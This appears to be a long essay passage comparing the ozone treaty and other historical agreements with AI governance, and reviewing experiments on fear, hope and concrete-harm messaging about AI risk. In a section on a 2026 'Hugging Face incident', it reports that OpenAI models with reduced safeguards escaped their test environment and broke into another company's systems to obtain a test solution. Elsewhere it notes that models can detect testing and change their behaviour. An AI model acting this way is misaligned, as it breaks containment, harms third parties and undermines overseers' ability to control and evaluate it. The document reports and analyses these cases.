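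The treaty also restricted trade. Countries that stayed outside could not buy the controlled chemicals from members or sell them products made with those chemicals. As more of the world economy joined, staying out meant losing more trade. This partly addressed the fear that restraint by one country would just help another.

### Later tightening and the state of the ozone layer

The treaty's most inventive feature may be how easily members can strengthen it. They can speed up cuts in a chemical it already covers by agreeing an adjustment, which takes effect automatically, though adding a new chemical requires an amendment that governments must ratify. They base these decisions on regular reports from expert panels. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They also added more chemicals in both years.

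Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to amend the ozone treaty to cut HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) reports that the amendment had 174 parties by August 2026.

Under the ozone treaty, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The UN-backed assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

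Individual years are a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026), a bulletin from the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the head of Europe's atmospheric monitoring service called its small size "a reassuring sign". The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). It peaked at 10.5 million square miles, mainly because unusual weather strengthened the winds that isolate Antarctic air. A scientist on the research team estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still as abundant as in 2000.

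A loophole in the treaty may matter more to the ozone layer's recovery than the weather does. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The treaty exempts this use because governments assumed that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the study found that about 3.6% escapes, that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI treaty might contain a similar loophole if it exempted models that companies use only internally, on the assumption that they never get out.

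Governments have also cut the fund's budget. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The budget for the previous three years was a record $965 million, and a UN expert panel had estimated a need for at least $1.28 billion. Donors including Australia and the United States said the previous sum had far exceeded what countries could use, so the cut may do less harm than the gap suggests.

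### What alarm did and what substitutes did

Solomon attributes the success to the problem being *personal*, *perceptible* and *practical*. Skin cancer made it personal, and satellite pictures made it perceptible. It was practical because other chemicals could do the same jobs. Some alternatives were very simple, and she says that lemon juice and water cleaned basic electronics fairly well. The first two qualities alarmed people, while the third is close to what Witte calls response efficacy.

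The ozone story contains several decisions, which make it possible to compare the two influences.

| Decision | Alarm | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American spray cans, 1974–78 | Moderate, over a predicted loss | Sticks and pumps already in the shops | Sales fell, and a ban followed |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Low, with no visible damage | Few for refrigeration | Research but no cuts |
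| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | High, after the Antarctic finding | Feasible but not yet on sale | Binding cuts |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Very low | Available, and industry wanted to sell them | Binding cuts in HFCs |

The best evidence that alarm helped produce the treaty is how quickly governments changed their commitments. In 1985 they promised to do research, and two and a half years later the same governments promised to cut CFCs. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was the most dramatic event in between. But the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later recalled that delegates left the hole out of their formal discussions because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. The hole probably affected the talks mainly by worrying voters, ministers and company lawyers. Solomon thinks manufacturers began to fear that courts would make them pay for damage to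 people's health.

The Kigali Amendment is the best evidence for the importance of substitutes. Solomon told Your Undivided Attention that there was hardly any popular demand for it, because most people had never heard of HFCs. Companies and environmental groups both wanted the change, and a divided US Senate ratified it in 2022 by the required two-thirds majority. But the negotiators already had an institution that earlier alarm had helped to create, and they might not have been able to build one with so little alarm.

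Accounts differ on how much the boycott mattered. Solomon doubts that anything would have happened without it, because it cost American companies sales and gave them a reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. Third Bit denies that this was a story about consumers at all and credits binding rules, trade sanctions and the fund. These explanations mostly concern different periods. Shoppers could give up spray cans on their own, but redesigning the world's refrigerators took an international rule, which the boycott helped make attractive to American industry.

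Both influences seem to have shaped Du Pont's change of position. The company looked for substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search once limits were coming, and soon after the treaty it announced that it had workable substitutes. Solomon calls it a myth that companies had the substitutes ready all along. Fear of regulation led them to finish developing the substitutes, which then made strict regulation affordable.

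### The test ban and gene editing

Harris says that nations signed a test ban treaty once the harmful effects of nuclear testing were clear. People were alarmed, and the threat was personal in Solomon's sense, because fallout had put radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

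The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand of them, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout without ending the competition that Harris describes. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the open air until 1980. Harris also credits people with creating a system of mutual monitoring, but the treaty had no inspectors. Its members could detect other explosions from far away, but they left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish them from earthquakes. A 1996 treaty banning all tests has a worldwide monitoring network, but the treaty has never come into force.

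His claim about gene editing is weaker. He says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent research that could lead to designer babies, but the two governments have no agreement on the subject. The nearest thing to one was a meeting in Washington in December 2015, organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until the technique was safe and had broad public support.

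That same month, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would involve embryos with heritable changes. The ban is a condition on the agency's budget and lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2003, China had told clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the guidelines carried little punishment. He Jiankui, the researcher behind the gene-edited babies of 2018, ignored them. China made the practice a crime only in 2021, with a sentence of up to seven years.

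The two countries therefore reached similar bans separately, and China's strongest rule came after the births. This is still evidence of restraint, because scientists in both countries condemned He and very few such births are known anywhere, but it doesn't show that rivals coordinated before anything went wrong.

In all three of Harris's cases, people could get most of what they wanted in another way. Manufacturers sold different chemicals, and the superpowers tested their bombs underground. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few families need gene editing. This pattern helps explain why the agreements were possible, and it makes an agreement on AI look harder than Harris's brief concession suggests.

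### When prevention looks like a false alarm

When people prevent a disaster, those who warned of it can seem to have exaggerated. The usual example is the millennium bug, a flaw that made some computers unable to handle dates after 1999. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Engineers replied that the repairs had prevented the problems. It is hard to say how much of the spending was necessary, since some countries that prepared less also had few problems.

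We would expect a quiet outcome whether somebody averted a real danger or the danger never existed. How much that outcome should change a person's mind depends on what they know about the precautions. Suppose two people each gave a danger a 50% chance of being real, and then nothing happened.

- One has never heard of any precautions and thinks a real danger would have led to disaster 90% of the time. Their belief that it was real should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.
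- The other knows about the precautions and thinks they had an 80% chance of preventing a real disaster. Their belief should fall only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

Both reason correctly, but the first lacks an important fact. A public that forgets the work of prevention will therefore tend to underestimate the original danger. Raskin suggests that people forget the ozone work partly because many scientists shared it and no single hero emerged.

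A constructive precedent can be less alarming than the writer intended because the old policy succeeded. A reader who thinks the ozone scare was exaggerated will learn nothing from it about controlling real dangers, and may decide that warnings about AI are exaggerated too. Another reader may accept that the ozone danger was real but remember it as a minor problem that officials solved, and then imagine AI as a danger of that size.

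The benefit of the ozone treaty is easier to show than that of most preventive measures, because the hole still opens every year, the measurements are public, and scientists can estimate what would have happened without the treaty. A NASA-led team simulated that world and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Writers can cite that figure to give readers some idea of what the treaty prevented. Simulations of a world without AI safety rules would be far less trustworthy, because nobody has equations for AI development comparable to those for atmospheric chemistry.

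People who now warn about AI will face the same difficulty. Harris ends his talk by hoping to return in eight years to celebrate how people solved the problem, but if they do solve it, his audience will probably argue about whether the problem ever existed.

### How far the ozone case fits AI

Raskin draws a hopeful lesson from the podcast interview. He answers the common claim that governments will act on AI only after a catastrophe by pointing out that the world acted on ozone before large numbers of people had suffered. That is true, and it counts against the claim. But governments had already measured severe damage to the ozone layer when they agreed to cut CFCs. The American spray-can ban is a better example of acting on a prediction alone, though it covered the uses that were easiest to give up.

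AI has no equivalent of the ozone measurements. Ozone depletion could be tracked with a few numbers, which hostile governments could check for themselves. Researchers can count how often an AI model deceives people in tests, but they disagree about how to judge the danger from those counts. Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification that some models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Satellites could measure ozone without this problem. He also admits that AI feels helpful to most people 99% of the time, which makes the danger hard to perceive.

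On *Your Undivided Attention*, Harris proposes to make the issue of AI more personal by talking about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. He compares this to the moment when scientists found ozone losses in the Arctic, much closer to where people live. The same chemicals thinned ozone over Antarctica and the Arctic, so people who feared harm to their own skin supported rules that dealt with the whole problem. The comparison is flawed because rules on AI companions could satisfy parents and do nothing about systems that escape control.

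The CFC and AI industries are most alike in their number of producers. Solomon recalls perhaps a dozen companies making CFCs, mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan, and Harris counts five or six leading AI companies. Both numbers are small enough for regulators to deal with. Unlike a chemical plant, however, a trained model can be downloaded, so rules for the leading AI developers would also have to cover the publication of trained models.

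Independent checks worked unusually well for CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that one of the banned gases was declining too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the cheating without any government letting inspectors in. Secret AI training releases no gas that a foreign laboratory could measure, although large data centres use noticeable amounts of electricity. The treaty's trade measures have a closer counterpart in AI, because countries could refuse to sell advanced chips to those that stayed outside an agreement.

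The comparison is weakest on substitutes. People wanted refrigerators and spray deodorant, and did not care which gases these used. Companies want AI for its capabilities, which are also the source of much of its danger. On *The Great Simplification*, Harris described AI as both a "positive infinity" of benefit and a negative infinity of risk. Specialised systems, such as a model that only designs proteins, could replace general ones for some purposes, but a company hoping to automate most office work would not accept them as an equivalent.

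Solomon raised this difficulty before Harris did in their conversation. She said that CFC manufacturers had little to gain by staying in the business, whereas AI companies are thinking about enormous profits, so the public would have to push harder. Harris added that those companies treat lawsuits as a minor cost. Solomon also doubted that the public was familiar enough with AI to push at all, and reminded him that people who value technical progress may not share his fears.

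Her best reply to the lack of substitutes is the example of car emissions. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required manufacturers to cut several pollutants from new cars by about 90%, although nobody yet knew how. Executives told Congress it was impossible. According to a story in Solomon's book, a General Motors engineer followed a congressional aide into the men's room and told him that the company could build a clean car if Congress ordered one. The industry missed the original deadline but later met the standard using the catalytic converter.

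A legislature could likewise require AI developers to show that their systems are controllable before releasing them, and leave the method to the engineers. Regulators would need a test as reliable as measuring exhaust, which they do not have, and the will to keep unsafe systems off the market if no solution appeared. Delay could also do more harm than it did with the catalytic converter, when it meant a few more years of smog, because a way to control superintelligence could be useless if a company had already built such a system.

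A writer on AI can recommend the ozone treaty's ability to change more confidently than any other part of it. Governments began with modest limits, had independent experts report on the evidence, and could tighten the rules without renegotiating the whole treaty. An AI agreement would need this flexibility even more, since AI changes much faster than refrigeration. The approach still depends on the world surviving the early years under weak rules. Solomon makes a related point, that one should ask how hard a mistake would be to undo. By that test CFCs were a recoverable mistake, since they last for decades but the ozone layer can heal within a lifetime.

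### "The AI Doc"

Harris has kept combining alarm with hope. He appears in the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached American cinemas on 27 March 2026. "Apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist". The director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father when he made the film, and interviews both people who fear AI and people who welcome it.

Two days before the release, The Great Simplification published an interview in which Harris offered a different kind of hope from that in his TED talk. Asked what was new, he joked that his organisation had closed because it had solved everything. In this imagined future, the United States and China had signed an agreement on AI, a huge lawsuit had reformed social media, and he was painting in Bali. Unlike the ozone treaty, this scenario contains nothing a sceptic can check.

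He then described dangers including mass unemployment, surveillance, extreme concentrations of wealth and AI that nobody can control. Partway through, he admitted he was probably "throwing way too much" at his listeners, and said that people who feel overwhelmed shut down. He answered that seeing the danger clearly is the opposite of being a doomer, because it lets people ask what they would rather steer towards.

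## What message tests show about fear, hope and concrete harm

Researchers can test Harris's claim that overwhelmed people shut down, as well as the claim that a past success will encourage readers. They usually give different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Several researchers have done this with messages about AI, but mostly to compare alarming texts with hopeful or neutral ones, and hardly anyone has tested historical examples.

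### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

Johanna Roniger came closest to testing the two styles against each other, in an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. This early work probably dates from 2023 or 2024, since she copied questions from 2023 polls and a reader commenting on her results mentioned a US presidential election.

She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control and read none of these.

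| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI, from 1 to 7? | Fear raised the rating most, then the mixed article, then hope |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs? | All three articles raised support. Hope had the highest average, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance |
| Should developers pause some AI work for six months? | Fear raised support most |
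| Will you read more about AI risk or talk about it? | Fear and hope both raised people's intentions slightly |

The fear article had its clearest effect at the ends of the risk scale. Among its readers, 9% gave the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group (roughly 27 and 6 people, if the groups were equal in size). Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. However, readers found the article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

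Roniger thinks the hope article did well on regulation partly because readers found it credible and partly because they were more confident that regulation would work. That fits Witte's account of efficacy. But people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. She randomly assigned articles, not emotions, so she could not establish that any feeling caused an opinion.

The hope article built at least as much support as the fear article for setting up a regulator, but less for stopping work, and people who felt more hopeful were less inclined to support a pause. This is relevant to critics of constructive precedents, who predict that reassured readers will favour measures too weak for the danger. On this evidence, a writer who wants ordinary regulation could use either tone, while one who wants a halt has more reason to alarm people.

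This evidence is weak, though. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles may explain the results. Her groups were also small for comparing one persuasive text with another. With 300 people in each, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the average effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals as a whole (0.29). She could easily have missed a real difference between fear and hope.

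Another experiment suggests that a text's content matters more than its wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans before and after they read a packet of articles, and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most had read neutral explanations of AI. Some of these explanations described AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how the models "think", and others avoided such language. The difference had little or no effect on readers' opinions.

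The other 97 people read excerpts about severe dangers, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and their opinions shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues included this group only to check that a single reading session could change people's opinions. They did not test hopeful excerpts for comparison, and they asked their questions right after the reading, so they did not measure how long the change lasted.

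### Jobs, children and extinction

Participants in the tests so far read about AI because researchers asked them to, but a campaigner has to choose a subject that people will care about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor choice. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

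The researchers used best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. For each question, the person picked the most and least compelling messages, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract a message's "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 best picks and 150 worst, would score 0.25. Because people have to choose between messages, they cannot call all of them important.

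Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk messages came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those weapons could kill millions of people, so the existential risk messages may have done poorly more because extinction seemed abstract than because it seemed severe.

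A ranking like this does not measure whether anyone's attitude changed. Every question produces one best message and one worst, so some theme must finish first and another last, whether all the messages are persuasive or none are. If messages about jobs raised support for regulation by ten percentage points and messages about extinction raised it by eight, the ranking could look the same as if the extinction messages had no effect.

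People also had to guess what would move them to act, and the researchers did not check whether anybody acted. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most compelling theme, may therefore be a weak one for getting people to contact a representative.

The authors work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They know how campaigns work, but they have a professional stake in the idea that better messages would help. They say extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

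Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously. They want to raise AI's *salience*, its importance to people relative to other public issues, because politicians have little reason to resist industry lobbying on a subject voters rarely think about. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots that harm children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help against larger dangers.

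They admit that such a campaign could stall once governments set age limits for chatbots. Harris's proposal to talk about AI companions has the same weakness. Soares would add that campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs will sound as if they are hiding something.

Some critics of the AI industry have worried that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already under way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. People who had read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi said public debate should not be "either-or". The finding removes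 one common objection to worst-case framing, but not Harding's version of it, which was about how research money is divided.

### The Hugging Face incident

The extinction messages that did so badly in October 2025 required people to imagine something unprecedented, but nine months later campaigners had a real event to describe.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models were trying to get the test's solution, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. In *The Hugging Face incident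 and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said its models had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk that summer and described the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and a second round on 13 and 20 August.

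The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who would previously have seen the argument as fearmongering.

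The event that persuaded them was also a precedent, in this case for harm. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected American opinion and policy. They think it worked because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People had no comparable memories of losing control of AI until the Hugging Face incident, which gave them a small one.

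The improvement may mean less than it seems to. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the rest of the script more convincing.

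Engagious summarises the incident as involving deception, but the opening summary of OpenAI's account lists unauthorised communication, exploited security flaws and access to another company's systems, not deception. An accurate text would also say that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its models during a test, but much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

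In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This finding may matter more to writers than the change of script. They may not need the worst case at all to argue for measures like these. It is more relevant to a treaty or a halt, which demands greater sacrifices and is harder to justify by pointing to everyday harms.

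Participants had more doubts about whether the rules would work. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men asked what would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" In Witte's terms, these are doubts about efficacy, which a constructive precedent might answer. The narrative Engagious recommends does not include such a precedent. It goes from present problems to Hugging Face, then to future catastrophe, then to regulation.

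Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script written to oppose the safety message, and it did poorly. Participants did not believe its promises of rapidly improving health, food production and economic growth. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or act as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

### Why praise for AI is different

More modest praise can work better. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs or no text. The positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while the negative text lowered it by about 29.

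Support for regulating AI companies moved much less. It rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined result was not quite statistically significant (one-sided *p* = 0.069). If the positive text had no effect, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time. The effect was somewhat clearer when a journalist delivered the positive message, with support falling by 6 points.

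People who read about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, but those who read about its environmental benefits did not become more optimistic. This may be because the text on energy use discussed AI broadly, while the text on benefits concentrated on energy efficiency in buildings.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, measured trust in two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions emphasised progress and others risk. The progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when the article described the chatbot in plain terms. For articles that called it warm or precise, the researchers' estimates imply differences of about 0.03 and −0.05, which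 are practically zero.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and then talked to a chatbot themselves. The article's framing had no detectable direct effect on trust, but the progress version made people slightly less afraid, and people who were less afraid trusted the chatbot slightly more. A favourable article may matter less once people have used the technology.

The texts in these experiments praised AI itself, so the results do not show that constructive precedents make readers complacent. An article about energy savings from AI gives readers a reason to want AI and perhaps to leave it unregulated, whereas an account of the ozone treaty could leave them both more worried about AI and more confident that rules can work.

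The two kinds of positive message can still overlap. IVF has given many families children they wanted, and a reader who learns that it was once controversial may conclude that AI's critics will look foolish too. If so, the precedent would partly work as praise. This is less likely with CFCs or nuclear weapons in orbit, because few people think well of either.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) recommends another kind of positive message. The guide advises researchers and advocates to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and instead explain how people can design AI openly so that it reduces bias, gives marginalised communities more power and serves the public. Like Harris, FrameWorks Institute objects to presenting harm as inevitable. But its alternative is a picture of a better future, and it addresses social harms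 such as bias, which people can correct after they appear. Its advice may therefore not suit a writer whose subject is extinction.

### When feelings, beliefs and actions part ways

Most of these tests ask people what they think. Research on climate change, which has a longer record, shows that one kind of response can be a poor predictor of another.

In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a test of 11 climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. An alarming message increased people's willingness to share information the most, by about 12%. Making climate change feel closer increased belief in it the most, but only by about 2%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by less than 3%. None of the 11 increased how much tedious work people would do to get real trees planted, and several reduced it.

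A writer who wanted these messages to be shared widely would therefore choose alarm, and one who wanted policy support would choose the letter, but neither choice would get more trees planted. The best-known warnings about AI may be famous partly because people readily share frightening news.

Stronger emotion does not guarantee action either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment in which people received AI-written messages styled as coming from someone in the future. The messages stirred emotions but did not increase engagement in climate action, and a letter from the reader's own imagined future child did not do meaningfully better than one from a stranger. The researchers cautiously suggest that showing a good and a bad outcome in the same message may make the good one seem less achievable.

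That would be a problem for anyone who, like Harris, wants to describe the danger without softening it and then offer hope. But this is a tentative reading of one experiment, in which the hopeful part was an imagined future. A past success might be more convincing beside an alarming forecast, because it has already happened.

Campaigners also hope that making AI's dangers feel personal will lead people to support action. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two other subjects in *The As-If Machine*. People used an AI system to help write a story about their own lives, set either after cuts to science funding or during a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same subject.

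| Subject | People in the experiment | Gain in how close the risk felt | Gain in support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.16 standard deviations |
| Satellite cyberattack | 894 | 0.38 standard deviations | 0.54 standard deviations |

Both risks came to feel closer by nearly the same amount, but policy opinions changed more than three times as much for satellites. The two experiments measured policy opinions with different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive than AI. If that explains the result, personal stories about AI could become less persuasive as parties take sides.

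Opinions on science funding changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Newcomers' opinions also changed most in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, which suggests that writers have the most influence on readers who have not yet formed a view.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals on environmental topics had an average effect near zero. This is another reason to think that results about sunscreen or cigarettes are probably too optimistic a guide to what a frightening book about AI will achieve.

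### Testing the historical example itself

The main disagreement in this debate is about which past events a writer should describe. There appears to be no published experiment that gives all participants the same facts about AI and changes only the historical example. The closest experiment is about foreign policy.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. In some versions, the president justified the response with a historical comparison. If China invaded Taiwan, for example, the president might cite the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Eden had also drawn on the 1930s when he compared Nasser to Hitler.

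On average, a comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share who expected the policy to succeed by about 8 points, which gives some support to the idea that a precedent can strengthen belief in a remedy. The largest gain, about 14 points, was in favourable opinions of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history. Precedents may therefore persuade partly by making the speaker look well informed. Comparisons persuaded people more than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no more than expert advice did.

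In one part of the research, participants read the president's case for sending troops to stop mass killing in Myanmar, which cited the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. Some read that American intervention in Bosnia had succeeded because it saved lives, and others that it had failed because it came too late. Blair and colleagues expected the failure to be more persuasive, since people tend to dwell on bad outcomes, but found no evidence that it was.

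This result counts slightly against both sides of the AI debate, since both assume that a story's ending matters a great deal. But both versions of the Bosnian story recommended prompt intervention. The researchers measured approval of a policy and did not ask how dangerous the crisis seemed. One experiment that finds no difference is also weak evidence that there is none.

Some comparisons had no clear effect. In a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, the president cited the Vietnam War or the Philippine-American War to argue against overthrowing the Iranian government, but the proposal was a limited strike on nuclear sites. Blair and colleagues suggest that a comparison works best when it directly supports what the speaker wants to do. If this also holds for AI, citing Hiroshima would probably do little to build support for annual safety reports.

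An experiment testing messages about AI could settle more of the argument. Every participant would read the same account of the danger and the same policy proposal. One group would also read about a constructive precedent, another would read about a catastrophic one, and a third would read an unrelated passage of equal length, perhaps about the history of computing.

If the constructive text were about ozone and the catastrophic one about the atomic bomb, researchers could not tell whether readers had responded to the ending or to the technology. A better test would take both endings from the same field, then repeat the comparison in a second field so that the result did not depend on one story.

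| Ending | Nuclear weapons | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | The pause on DNA experiments in the 1970s and the conditions agreed at Asilomar |
| Catastrophic | The destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 | The 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people |

After reading, participants would answer questions of four kinds:

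- **Perceived risk:** how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
- **Efficacy:** whether the proposed policy would work, and whether people like them could help to bring it about.
- **Policy support:** whether they favour a mild rule, such as compulsory incident reports, and a drastic one, such as an international halt. Roniger's results suggest that the two can respond differently.
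- **Accuracy:** what they remember of the evidence, and what they think the historical example proves.

Since the true risk is unknown, researchers could measure accuracy by testing readers on a fact that every version contains. For example, all the texts could say that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5%. If people who had read about Asilomar later remembered 1%, or people who had read about Hiroshima remembered 30%, the example would have distorted their memory of the evidence. Researchers could also ask readers whether the example shows that controlling a dangerous technology is possible or likely. Anyone who answered "likely" after reading one success story would have made the mistake that critics of hand-picked precedents fear.

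The differences may be small, so the experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,570 people for each type of text, or about 4,700 in all. That is less than half the number who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Defenders of constructive precedents would expect efficacy to rise while perceived risk stayed the same. Their critics would expect both perceived risk and support for a halt to fall. If efficacy rose and perceived risk fell, both sides would be partly right, and the answers on policy would show which effect was stronger. The researchers should also question participants again a few months later and give them a real chance to write to their representative, because the climate experiments found a wide gap between what people said and what they did.
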